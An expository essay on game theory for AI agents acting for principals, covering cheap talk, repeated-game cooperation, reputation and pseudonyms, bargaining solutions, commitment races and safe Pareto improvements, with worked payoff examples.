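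No matter how closely the parties' interests align, there is also a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information. If the supplier ignores the retailer and always builds 0.5, the retailer may as well talk at random, and if the retailer talks at random, the supplier is right to ignore it. Farrell and Rabin find this implausible between parties who share a language and have no reason to lie. They argue that people start from the usual meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

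The supplier's average loss is 0.083 under babbling and 0.031 in the two-message equilibrium. The retailer's loss falls by the same amount, so both sides prefer the informative equilibrium. The supplier would do better still by binding itself to build whatever the retailer requested. The retailer would always ask for 0.1 too much, but the supplier would lose only 0.01.

Longer conversations can also help, and software agents can send many messages using few resources. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) shows that a long exchange of messages improves on a short one when the difference in interests lies between 0.125 and about 0.35. The upper part of that range includes cases where a single message would convey nothing.

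A speaker can convey some information even when it wants the same outcome whatever the facts are. In an example from Wolitzky's notes, a seller knows how much a buyer would value each of two products and cares only about making a sale. The seller can credibly say which product is better, because lying would make a sale less likely. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. The equilibrium may be fragile, because a slightly higher commission on one product would give the seller a reason to recommend it regardless of which is better.

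### Announcing intentions

Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to an announcement about future action. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Suppose two agents must exchange orders in the same data format and have no preference between formats. "I will use format A" passes both tests, since an agent gains nothing by misleading its partner about the format.

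Coordination is harder if the agents prefer different formats but would still rather match than not. Each can credibly announce its own favourite, but if both do, the announcements don't settle which format to use. Rabin showed in 1994 that if the agents can keep talking, then in every plausible equilibrium each gets at least what it would get under the other's favourite format, because it can always accept the other's choice.

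A promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails both tests, because the supplier would rather defect and wants the retailer to believe the promise whether or not the supplier plans to keep it. The Stag Hunt is harder to judge. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch rabbits alone.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
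| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If Artemis says that she will hunt stag and Calliope believes her, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it. The announcement is therefore self-committing. But Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that Artemis would make it even if she planned to hunt rabbits, because she catches more of them when Calliope is away after the stag. He argued that Calliope therefore learns nothing from the announcement. Calliope also has a lot to lose, so hunting stag gives her more on average only if she is over 87.5 per cent sure that Artemis will join her.

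Farrell and Rabin accept that the argument has force but suspect that talk would help anyway. One reason to agree is that Artemis would break her word only if she expected Calliope to disbelieve it. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the disagreement in the laboratory and found that people coordinated well when they sent the message before choosing their action. Talk may also affect language models in ways that neither test covers. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, found that non-binding messages cut the rate at which small models switched actions between rounds from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent.

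### Promises backed by future dealings

A party that cannot rely on words can look at past conduct instead. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared cheap talk with seeing an opponent's previous action in a laboratory experiment. Each led to more cooperation than no information did, and which worked better depended on the game. Past conduct matters most when the same parties expect to meet again, because each can then make its future behaviour depend on what the other does now.

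Suppose the supplier and the retailer play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability δ of another. Both cooperate until somebody defects, and from then on both defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating expects 2 in every round, or 2/(1 − δ) in total. One who defects gets 3 now and 1 in each later round. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

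Defecting gains a player 1 immediately and loses it 1 in every later round, so cooperating is worthwhile only if the player expects at least one later round on average. The threat to respond by defecting forever is credible because defecting is each player's best reply to a partner who will always defect. If a rival's offer raises the immediate gain to 2, the probability of another round, δ, must be at least 2/3. It must be higher still for an agent that values later income less than present income.

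Repetition also makes talk more useful. If δ is 0.8, the players expect to play five rounds. The table gives their expected totals, with the supplier's first, when each either follows the conditional rule or always defects.

| | Retailer follows the rule | Retailer always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier follows the rule** | 10, 10 | 4, 7 |
| **Supplier always defects** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

This is a Stag Hunt, so a promise to follow the rule is now self-committing. Aumann's objection applies, because a supplier that plans to cheat still wants the retailer to cooperate in the first round. But trusting the promise is much less risky than it was for Calliope. The retailer does better by following the rule if it thinks the supplier is at least 25 per cent likely to follow it too.

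This cooperation breaks down if the players know which round is last. Both defect in that round because they have no future cooperation to lose, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. In practice, people often cooperate anyway in long games with a known end. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, discuss one explanation, which is that each player thinks the other might be a type that rewards cooperation even against its own interest. A slight chance of this can be enough, because ordinary players then gain by imitating that type.

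Fudenberg and Maskin also proved a general result for games without a known end. If the players are patient enough and the game is likely enough to continue, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can produce any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could hold it to. After a defection, the players punish for a set number of rounds and then resume cooperation. They also punish any player who refuses to take part in the punishment. The result holds for every two-player game, but with three or more players, the group must also be able to reward each player separately for carrying out punishments.

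In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the repeated-game folk theorem allows almost the same outcomes that Kalai and colleagues obtained in a single round with visible commitment devices. Neither result predicts which of these outcomes the players will reach.

### Forgiveness and mistaken blame

Permanent punishment hurts the victim as much as the offender. After a defection, each player would get 2 per round by resuming cooperation but only 1 by punishing. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) argues that players who can talk would probably agree to overlook the offence. But a player who expects forgiveness has no reason to cooperate. Negotiation helps the players agree to cooperate, but it also lets them cancel the threat that supports their cooperation.

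The remedy is a punishment that the victim wants to carry out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the offender can do penance by cooperating for one round while the victim defects, after which both return to cooperation. The victim gets 3 in that round, so it has no reason to forgive the offender early. The offender gets 0 instead of 2. Since defecting gained only 1, the penance deters it if 2δ ≥ 1, so again δ must be at least 1/2. The same condition deters the offender from postponing the penance, because defecting again gains 1 now but leaves the penance for the next round. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) confirms that renegotiation does not change the threshold in this game.

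Renegotiation limits what players can sustain in some repeated games. When two firms sell the same product and compete on price, the folk theorem lets them share monopoly profits in almost any proportion. In Farrell and Maskin's analysis, only splits that give each firm at least about 32 per cent survive renegotiation. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a faulty step in the general proof and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. Economists still disagree about how to model renegotiation, a problem that *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* calls a longstanding challenge.

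So far each player has seen exactly what the other did. In practice, the retailer may see only a late delivery and not know whether the supplier sold its capacity to someone else or had a breakdown. Suppose each round of honest dealing has a 10 per cent chance of an accident that looks like cheating. Under permanent punishment, an accident ends cooperation after ten rounds on average, even if the parties would otherwise trade for ever. Honest traders can expect less future cooperation, so the condition becomes 0.9δ ≥ 1/2, and δ must be at least 0.56.

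Undetected cheating can raise the threshold further. If there are no accidents but the victim notices only half of all defections, δ must be at least 2/3. Shorter punishments waste less after an accident, but they also deter less. AI agents can also cause accidents by misreading instructions.

### Reputation among changing partners

A retailer that deals with a new supplier every week cannot punish last week's supplier, but other retailers can if they learn what happened. According to *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to make language models cooperate, this requires that players can see enough of a new partner's history and are likely to play again, though possibly with someone else.

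How much history is enough depends on whether a record distinguishes cheating from punishment. Suppose each record lists only its owner's past actions. A player who defects against a known cheat then gets the same bad mark as one who defects against an honest partner. Under the payoffs used here, a player gains 1 by defecting in either case. If the bad mark lowers the player's future payoffs by more than 1, nobody will punish cheats, and if it lowers them by less, nobody will cooperate with honest partners.

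*Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) studies a large population in which each player's record depends only on that player's own past actions. It finds that no strict equilibrium, one in which each player would lose by deviating, supports cooperation if defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) removes this difficulty by letting a record depend on what both players did in each match. An equilibrium can then support any action that gives players strictly more than the minimum the others could force on them. Judging a partner fairly may still require looking into the history of that partner's partners. According to Tewolde and colleagues, people seem to rely on simpler rules that consider only a partner's own conduct.

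Repetition does not deter cheating if a player can discard its record. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses a market where strangers meet at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. With permanent names, traders can cooperate with newcomers and punish only those who have cheated, provided each trader has at least an even chance of staying for another round. If new names are free, a trader can cheat, change its name and be treated as a newcomer again. *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms* (Feldman and Chuang, 2005) calls this whitewashing.

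The threat that everyone will defect forever after a single offence could, in principle, still keep the traders honest, but one mistake or one malicious trader would then destroy the whole market. In a more robust arrangement, known as "paying dues", established traders defect against each newcomer for one round while the newcomer cooperates. Offenders receive the same treatment during penance, so they can no longer escape it by changing names. Friedman and Resnick proved that, once occasional mistakes are possible, no equilibrium in a large market can sustain substantially more cooperation than paying dues does. Honest newcomers lose out, getting 0 in their first round when they could have had 2.

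An entry fee could replace the dues, though it might keep out traders with little money. Friedman and Resnick also propose a certificate that gives each person a single name in each market without revealing their identity. Someone must check that nobody obtains a second certificate.

### Which identity would carry an AI agent's reputation?

A reputation could attach to one running copy of an agent, the model behind it, an account name or the principal. The theory gives two criteria for choosing among them. A reputation deters cheating only if a bad record hurts whoever decides whether the agent cheats, and it helps a partner predict the agent's behavior only if the system still behaves as it did when it earned the record.

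A single copy of an agent is a poor choice for attaching a record to, because the copy can be deleted. If the retailer deletes its agent after every deal, a record attached to that copy has no future value, and if the deletion date is public, everybody knows which round is the last. The retailer remains in business, so if the record belongs to the retailer, the relevant δ is the chance that it will trade again, however briefly each of its agents exists.

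A trader that can copy itself can also multiply its deals faster than others can update its record. Suppose it earns a good reputation by making one deal per round, then uses copies to make nine deals at once and cheats in all of them. It gains 9 immediately and loses 1 in each later round, so only a δ of 0.9 or more would deter it. A market could guard against this by limiting how quickly a trader may expand. If each copy had its own record instead of sharing one, the owner could cheat with one copy at a time and keep trading through the rest.

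When partners pool the records of all of a company's copies, they also count every copy's innocent failures against the company. If a company runs 100 copies and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of an innocent failure in a given round, at least one fails in 63 per cent of rounds. Permanent punishment for a single failure would soon shut out every large, honest company. Partners would have to judge the company's rate of failure instead, which takes longer and allows a little deliberate cheating.

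A record predicts an agent's behavior less well after an update, because the agent may act differently with a new model or new instructions while keeping its old name. Treating every updated agent as a newcomer would be no better, because a company could cheat and then blame the previous version. The principal should keep its record through an update, and partners should also check which version produced it. A record attached only to the model would deter little cheating, because when thousands of companies use the same model, one company's cheating barely changes the model's average, while that company keeps the whole gain.

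These considerations favour attaching reputation mainly to the principal and recording the agent's version alongside. But a principal can change its name too, for example by trading through a new company. Registration then acts as an entry fee, which discourages whitewashing only if it exceeds what the owner can gain by cheating and starting again. Clark and colleagues found in 2019 that simple records support no cooperation in strict equilibrium if players can erase them, which suggests that much depends on preventing whitewashing.

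### What each kind of commitment requires

Talk alone can change what agents do only if their interests partly overlap. When they don't, as in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise is credible only with a commitment device or repeated interaction, and these have different requirements.

| | Binding commitment | Promise backed by future dealings |
|---|---|---|
| **Further dealings** | None needed | Likely enough to outweigh the gain from cheating |
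| **What the other side must see** | The device and its terms, before acting | Past conduct, and often the reasons for it |
| **Who enforces it** | A court, a mediator, the holder of a stake or the code itself | Partners who are willing to punish |
| **Identity** | Somebody who must pay any penalty, unless the code itself prevents a breach | A name that is costly to replace |
| **A large one-off temptation** | A hard device holds, and a fine holds up to its size | Fails once the gain exceeds the value of future dealings |

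The parties can also combine a stake with repetition. Suppose each trader deposits a stake of 0.5, which it forfeits the first time it cheats. The stake is too small to make a promise binding in a single round, because a trader would still gain 0.5 by cheating. In the repeated game with permanent punishment, the stake lowers the probability of another round needed to sustain cooperation from 1/2 to 1/3.

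## Bargaining when each side can lock in a demand

The folk theorems do not determine which agreement the parties will reach. Suppose the supplier and the retailer can earn 100 together, and nothing if they fail to agree. Every division of the full 100 is efficient, and each side would rather take a small share than none. Schelling wrote that such talks have "no resting place", because wherever they stop, at least one party would have conceded more to avoid a breakdown, and the other party knows this.

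### Two rules for dividing the gain

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two fully informed and equally skilled bargainers should each expect to get. The answer depends on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Nash's rule for choosing an agreement rests on four conditions:

1. No other agreement would make both parties better off.
2. Parties in identical positions get identical payoffs.
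3. Measuring a party's payoff in different units does not change the agreement.
4. Ruling out agreements that the parties would not have chosen does not change the one they choose.

Only one rule meets all four. If an agreement gives the parties u₁ and u₂, and disagreement gives them d₁ and d₂, the rule picks the agreement that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

among those that leave neither party worse off than disagreement would. When both parties value money in proportion to its amount, they split the gain from agreement equally, so the supplier and the retailer get 50 each.

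Payoffs here also reflect attitudes to risk. Suppose the retailer's payoff is the square root of the money it receives, so it values a certain 25 as much as an even chance of 100 or nothing. The product is then largest when the supplier gets 67 and the retailer 33. Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that a bargainer does better against a more cautious opponent, which gives each side a reason to seem less cautious than it is.

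The fourth condition is controversial. Suppose a regulation stops the retailer from taking more than 50. Nash's rule still gives each side 50, because the cap removes only divisions they would not have chosen. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces the fourth condition with a requirement that a party should not lose when its own opportunities improve and the other's maximum possible gain stays the same. The paper's rule gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. With the cap, the supplier could gain at most 100 and the retailer at most 50, so they get about 67 and 33, two thirds of each maximum.

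The supplier will naturally prefer this rule and the retailer will prefer Nash's. Each can defend its choice with a plausible principle.

### Patience, outside offers and threats

Ariel Rubinstein's model of 1982 describes the haggling itself. The parties take turns to propose a division until one of them accepts, and each round of delay makes the money worth less to them. Let δ₁ be the value to the supplier now of receiving 1 a round later, and δ₂ the same for the retailer. Whoever proposes offers the other side just enough to stop it from waiting to make its own proposal. If s₁ is the supplier's share when it proposes and s₂ the retailer's share when it proposes, then

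1 − s₁ = δ₂s₂ and 1 − s₂ = δ₁s₁, which give s₁ = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

If both values are 0.9, the supplier proposes 53 for itself and the retailer accepts at once. If the retailer's value falls to 0.8, the supplier gets 71. When offers follow each other quickly, as they can between software agents, the advantage of proposing first disappears and relative patience decides the split. A party that loses value half as fast as the other gets two thirds. Kıbrıs notes that with equal patience, the outcome approaches Nash's solution.

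An outside offer can also shift the division. If the supplier would earn 30 from another customer after a breakdown, the gain from agreement is only 70, and Nash's rule gives the supplier 30 + 35 = 65. But in Rubinstein's game, a supplier that is free to leave at any time would rather stay and collect 50 than leave for 30, so its threat to leave is not credible and the split remains equal. The 30 raises the supplier's share only if something outside its control might end the talks.

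A party can also move the disagreement point on purpose. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cover threats. Each party first chooses a threat, which it must carry out if the talks fail. Suppose the supplier threatens a lawsuit that would cost it 10 and the retailer 30. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−10, −30), so agreement is now worth 140 more to the two parties together than disagreement. Each gets half of that gain, 70, on top of its disagreement payoff, which leaves the supplier with 60 and the retailer with 40.

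The supplier gains from the threat because a lawsuit would hurt the retailer more than the supplier. But the threat has to be binding, because the supplier would lose 10 and gain nothing by suing after talks break down. If the retailer can make the same threat in return, the split goes back to 50 each, but each side now loses 40 if talks break down, instead of nothing.

### Two demands of 60

Now suppose the supplier and the retailer must each lock in a demand of 60 or 40 without seeing the other's choice. Each gets what it demanded if the demands add up to 100 or less, and otherwise both get nothing.

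| | Retailer demands 40 | Retailer demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier demands 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| **Supplier demands 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

This is another version of Chicken. It has two equilibria in which one side demands 60 and the other 40, and nothing in the game favours either. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides randomise. If the retailer demands 60 with probability *p*, the supplier gets 40 for certain by demanding 40, and 60(1 − *p*) on average by demanding 60. These are equal when *p* is 1/3, so in the mixed equilibrium each side demands 60 a third of the time. The demands then conflict 1/9 of the time, and each side gets 40 on average.

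Each side would do equally well by always demanding 40, so on average neither gains from being able to demand more. Together they lose an average of 20 of the 100, about 11 through conflict and the other 9 because some of the total goes unclaimed when both demand 40. If they could share the unclaimed amount, each would demand 60 only a fifth of the time, conflict would occur once in 25 attempts, and each would expect to receive 48.

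Nash (1953) studied a similar game in which the parties may demand any amount. Every pair of demands that adds up to 100 is an equilibrium. Nash narrowed these down by supposing that incompatible demands might occasionally succeed anyway. As that chance shrinks to zero, the equilibrium approaches his 1950 bargaining solution. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) contrasts this with Schelling's view that, in much the same situation, uncertainty about what the other side is locking in creates a serious risk of deadlock.

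### Backing down and holding out

A commitment may also turn out to be weaker than its maker intended. Schelling describes union officials who stir up their members before wage talks, so that they would risk losing their positions if they accepted much less than the $2 they demand. They could still back down, but at a cost. Vincent Crawford modelled this in 1982. In his model, as described in Dutta's *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (2012), both sides state demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each side learns its own cost of backing down and then decides whether to do so.

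Crawford found that disagreement can occur in equilibrium. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, found that every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement when high costs of backing down are unlikely. A simplified example shows why. Suppose two parties are dividing 100, and each party that demands 60 has an independent 10 per cent chance of getting stuck with the demand. Otherwise it can drop the demand at no cost. If one party is stuck, the other accepts 40. If neither is, they take 50 each. Each party does better by demanding 60 whatever the other does, because it gains 10 if it is the only one stuck, and both are rarely stuck. Both therefore demand 60, and the talks fail in the 1 per cent of cases where both are stuck.

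If the chance of getting stuck were above 20 per cent, a party that expected the other to demand 60 would do better to hold back, so one side could make the demand alone without conflict. Weak commitments therefore make some conflict unavoidable, though not much. Tatur found in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that outcomes approach a general form of the Nash solution as both sides' power to commit falls to zero.

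Conflict is easier to avoid when both sides know the cost of backing down and that cost rises with the size of the concession. In Dutta's 2012 model, an extreme demand strengthens the opponent's position. Suppose the total is 100, backing down costs each side 1 for every unit it concedes, and the supplier demands 90. The retailer can respond by demanding 50, so the two demands exceed the total by 40. Conceding would leave the retailer with 10 − 40 = −30, so it prefers a breakdown. The supplier would still get 50 − 40 = 10 by conceding, so it gives way.

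This reasoning rules out very unequal divisions. If backing down costs each side 1 per unit, each can end up with anything from 33 to 67. At 9 per unit, the range narrows to between 47 and 53. The side with the higher cost gets more, so if the supplier's cost is 18 and the retailer's is 9, the supplier gets between 64 and 68.

A party may also pretend to be unable to back down. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) model ordinary bargainers who can imitate stubborn types, which make one demand and never accept less. Suppose two parties are dividing 100, each has a 1 per cent chance of being a stubborn type that demands 60, and each day's delay reduces the value of any payment by 1 per cent. Ordinary bargainers on both sides demand 60 and wait for the other to give in. A party that waits another day loses 1 per cent of the 40 it could get by conceding now, or 0.4. It gains an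 extra 20 if the other concedes, so it is just willing to wait when the daily chance of a concession is 2 per cent. After about 230 days, only stubborn types are still holding out.

Each ordinary bargainer expects 40, as in the mixed equilibrium of the 60/40 game, though here most of the loss comes from delay. The supplier does better by imitating a type that makes a more modest demand of 55. If such types are equally rare, the retailer concedes immediately about 40 per cent of the time, and the supplier expects 46. Abreu and Gul show that delay disappears as stubborn types become very rare, provided there are types with many different demands to imitate. The shares then depend on patience, as in Rubinstein's model.

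That last result may not carry over to AI agents, because stubborn agents need not be rare. A principal can write a fixed demand into its agent's instructions, and if enough principals do so, neither agent will be bluffing in many of the deadlocks.

### The race to commit first

As in Chicken, a side that visibly locks in a demand for 60 first leaves the other to take 40, so each wants to commit before the other does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that advanced AI systems that choose purely by expected consequences could get caught in such a race. Such an agent gives in to a commitment it knows about whenever resisting would leave it worse off, so others have reason to commit before it does. Being first depends on what each agent knows, not on clock time. An agent loses its advantage once it learns of the other's commitment, so it may rush to commit before it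 has thought the matter through.

The race can also end with both sides committed. The Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, gives an example in its research agenda of April 2026. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may commit before either sees the other's commitment. This is Schelling's crossed-letters problem, and faster communication solves it only if verification is faster than commitment.

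In the 60/40 game, suppose that two agents that race have a probability *q* of both locking in 60 before either can verify the other's move, which leaves both with nothing. Otherwise each is equally likely to be first, and the loser gets 40. Each racer then expects 50(1 − *q*). An agent that stays out while the other races gets 40, so racing is better if *q* is below 20 per cent. At 15 per cent, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because both agents race and expect 42.5 each, though they could have had 50 each by agreeing to an equal split.

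Agents can end up in conflict even if neither means to take advantage of the other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing unreasonable demands. One considers anything above the Nash solution unreasonable, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In the example with the cap, the supplier would insist on 67 and the retailer on 50. Each considers its own demand reasonable, but the demands add up to 117, so both get nothing.

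One objection is that people seldom get into damaging fights over threats, so AI systems may not either. Kokotajlo replies that software could make devastating commitments more easily and more credibly than people, by changing its code. Kokotajlo accepts that concern for reputation usually outweighs the gain from bullying when the stakes are ordinary, and is not certain that commitment races are a big problem. They are therefore more of a worry in rare, high-stakes negotiations than in routine purchasing, where a company that deadlocks with its suppliers will soon change its agent's instructions.

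### Ways out of the race

The simplest reply is to wait, see what the other agent has locked in, and avoid a clash. But if the other agent expects this, it can demand 60 and leave the waiting agent with 40. Schelling noted that a party known to be unable to receive messages may have the advantage, because nobody can deter it by committing first. An agent could copy this by refusing to look at others' commitments. But if both agents refuse, they are back in the game where each chooses without seeing the other's demand.

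Parties that lock in incompatible demands can still reach agreement if their commitments expire. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) studies commitments that expire at random times and that negotiators can replace with new ones. The negotiators begin with incompatible demands and agree once one side's commitment expires, so they avoid permanent deadlock but lose value through delay. The terms are more equal when commitments expire faster.

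The supplier could instead make its demand conditional, asking for 60 but dropping to 40 if it verifies that the retailer has irrevocably locked in 60. This prevents a clash, but the retailer then knows it can safely lock in 60. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an agent that foresees this may stick with an unconditional demand, because the other side has reason to ask for more if the agent would revoke its commitment.

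DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show how bargaining can fail even when programs can read each other's code. Suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting, and their principals prefer different times. Each assistant could use a flexible program that insists on its own principal's preferred time but gives way if the other program is an unconditional demand. If each assistant believes the other will probably use the flexible program, its best choice is the unconditional demand. Both therefore make unconditional demands, and the meeting does not take place. Each assistant chose sensibly given its belief about the other, but that belief was wrong, and equilibrium analysis assumes that such mistakes do not happen.

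A graded response avoids rewarding high demands without causing the talks to fail at every disagreement. Suppose the retailer considers 50 fair and commits to accepting a demand of 60 only 80 per cent of the time. The supplier would then expect 48 from demanding 60, less than the 50 it could get by demanding half. If the supplier believes 60 is fair and insists on it, the talks fail one time in five instead of every time. But the supplier must know about this response before it locks in its demand. The retailer must also be able to bind itself to randomise, because once the demand has arrived, accepting the remaining 40 is always better than getting nothing.

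Some decision theories, such as updateless decision theory, would make an agent ignore who committed first. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation, including the other side's commitments. It may refuse a demand of 60 even though accepting would bring it 40, because a policy of refusing discourages the other side from making such demands. If the other side can predict this, it gains nothing by rushing to commit first.

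Updateless decision theory does not remove the need to commit, however. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats an agent's resolution to follow the theory as a commitment, and Kokotajlo compares adopting it to making many commitments at once. An agent with limited computing power must still decide how long to think before adopting a policy, and it has reason to adopt one early. Two updateless agents that start from different assumptions may also refuse each other's demands. If an opponent has already locked in a demand for 60 without considering how the agent would respond, the agent gets nothing by refusing.

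The parties could avoid this if they shared an idea of what is fair, and people often seem to. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of people divide €12. One person proposed a division and the other set a minimum acceptable share. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. When only the responder could commit in advance, responders committed to about half, though a purely self-interested one should have demanded €10. When both could commit at the same time, both chose close to half, and in the later rounds almost no money was wasted. Pairs who could not commit lost more to rejected offers.

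This is good evidence that the power to lock in demands need not lead to conflict. But half of €12 is an obvious compromise, and Chlaß and Miettinen attribute the pattern largely to reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity, motives an AI agent may lack. Agents that do care about fairness can still disagree about what it requires. For example, one may favour Nash's rule and another Kalai and Smorodinsky's. For this reason, the Center on Long-Term Risk favours safe Pareto improvements, which reduce the harm from a clash without requiring the parties to agree on a fair division.

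## Agreements that reduce the cost of conflict without settling who wins

Suppose the supplier and the retailer in the 60/40 game each expect the other to back down. Each then expects 60, so neither will accept an equal split, even though at least one of them is wrong. Asking them what they expect does not help, because each gains by claiming to be sure of winning. They may still be able to agree to make a clash less harmful, provided this doesn't change who is likely to back down.

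An agreement of this kind is a safe Pareto improvement. It changes how a game is played so that every party does at least as well as in the original game, however the original would have been played. The term comes from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022).

### The same contest without the war

In their main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each can demand the desert or hold back, and each can send an army or only its leader. A country that sends only its leader against an army gets −5 and its opponent gets 5, so both countries arm. They then face these payoffs:

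| | Country 2 demands | Country 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Country 1 holds back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries sent only their leaders, there would be no war, so rival demands would give each country 1 instead of −3. The other payoffs would stay the same.

Each country leaves the decision to a commission it trusts to bargain well. The countries can agree to tell their commissions to send only leaders, but to treat rival demands as if they were still worth −3. A country could do this by tying its commission's pay to that figure. The commissions then face the same payoffs as before. If they would have gone to war, they now make rival demands without armies, and each country gets 1. If one commission would have held back, it still does, and the countries' payoffs don't change.

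Each country's instruction must depend on the other country giving the matching one, as in a program equilibrium. Otherwise a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

The argument rests on two assumptions about the commissions:

1. They never choose a dominated action, and removing such actions from the game does not change how they play the rest of it.
2. They play games of identical structure alike. Two games have identical structure if one becomes the other when the actions are renamed and each player's payoffs are multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant.

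Neither assumption requires the countries to predict what the commissions will do. The second is less likely to hold for LLM agents, which may respond to the wording of a situation as well as to its payoffs.

Sometimes one side can make a safe improvement alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource. The second robot guards the resource closely because the first would steal from it. The first robot's owner can commit that robot to not stealing, which makes the guarding unnecessary. The owner also has the robot choose between projects as if the stealing and guarding continued, so the commitment does not affect which project either robot picks.

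### Chicken with a cheaper crash

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) works through a version of Chicken in which player 2 has a third option, to concede.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so by the first assumption it never concedes. But conceding produces a total of 8, while the other outcomes produce at most 6. The players can gain that extra value if they agree to share it.

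They do so through a token game, which the same researchers studied earlier in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025). Each player privately writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and both reveal their papers at once. The words would be cheap talk by themselves, but they matter because both players have already bound themselves to what they will do after each pair of words.

| Player 1 writes | Player 2 writes | What they then do | Player 1 pays player 2 | Final payoffs |
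|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | Dare | Both dare with probability 5/12; otherwise both swerve | 0 | −2, −2 |
| Dare | Swerve | Player 1 dares, player 2 concedes | 3 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve | Dare | Player 1 dares, player 2 concedes | 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve | Swerve | Player 1 dares, player 2 concedes | 4 | 4, 4 |

In the first row, the average payoff is 5/12 × (−9) + 7/12 × 3 = −2. In the other rows, the players start with payoffs of 8 and 0, which the payment then adjusts.

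Every final payoff equals 0.5*v* + 2.5, where *v* is what the player would have got from the same words in the original game. A payoff of −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and 5 stays at 5. The token game therefore has the same structure as the original without the option to concede, and by the second assumption the players treat the two alike. In the mixed equilibrium, for example, each player dares one time in six in both games, but its average payoff rises from 2.67 in the original to 3.83 in the token game. A player certain of winning gets 5 whether or not it agrees to the token game, while the loser gets 3 instead of 1.

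The remaining risk of a costly crash keeps the contest the same. If the players instead agreed to take 4 each whenever both wrote "dare", each would do better by writing "dare" whatever the other wrote. They would always end up with 4 each, and a player who had expected to win 5 would refuse the agreement.

### Burning, payments and bets

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also examine what players can gain from stronger commitments, such as committing to burn utility, which means destroying some of their own payoff. This can help when an improvement for one player would otherwise also raise the other's payoff and change the structure of the game. In one of their examples, player 2's payoffs must stay unchanged, but at an outcome worth 4 to player 1 and 0 to player 2, anything that raises player 1's payoff also raises player 2's. The players can switch to an outcome worth 5 each if player 2 then destroys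 its 5. In two-player games, however, burning never creates a safe improvement that benefits both players where none existed without it.

Payments between players help more often, even in games with no dominated actions. Suppose neither player can concede, and player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 for winning. The highest total is now 7, reached only when player 1 wins. If player 2 wins the token game, they can still let player 1 win and pay 4 to player 2. Player 1 then ends up with 2 instead of 1, and player 2 still gets 5. To preserve the structure, player 1's other payoffs must rise in proportion, so it loses 6 in a crash instead of 9. Player 2 gains nothing and still loses 9 in a crash.

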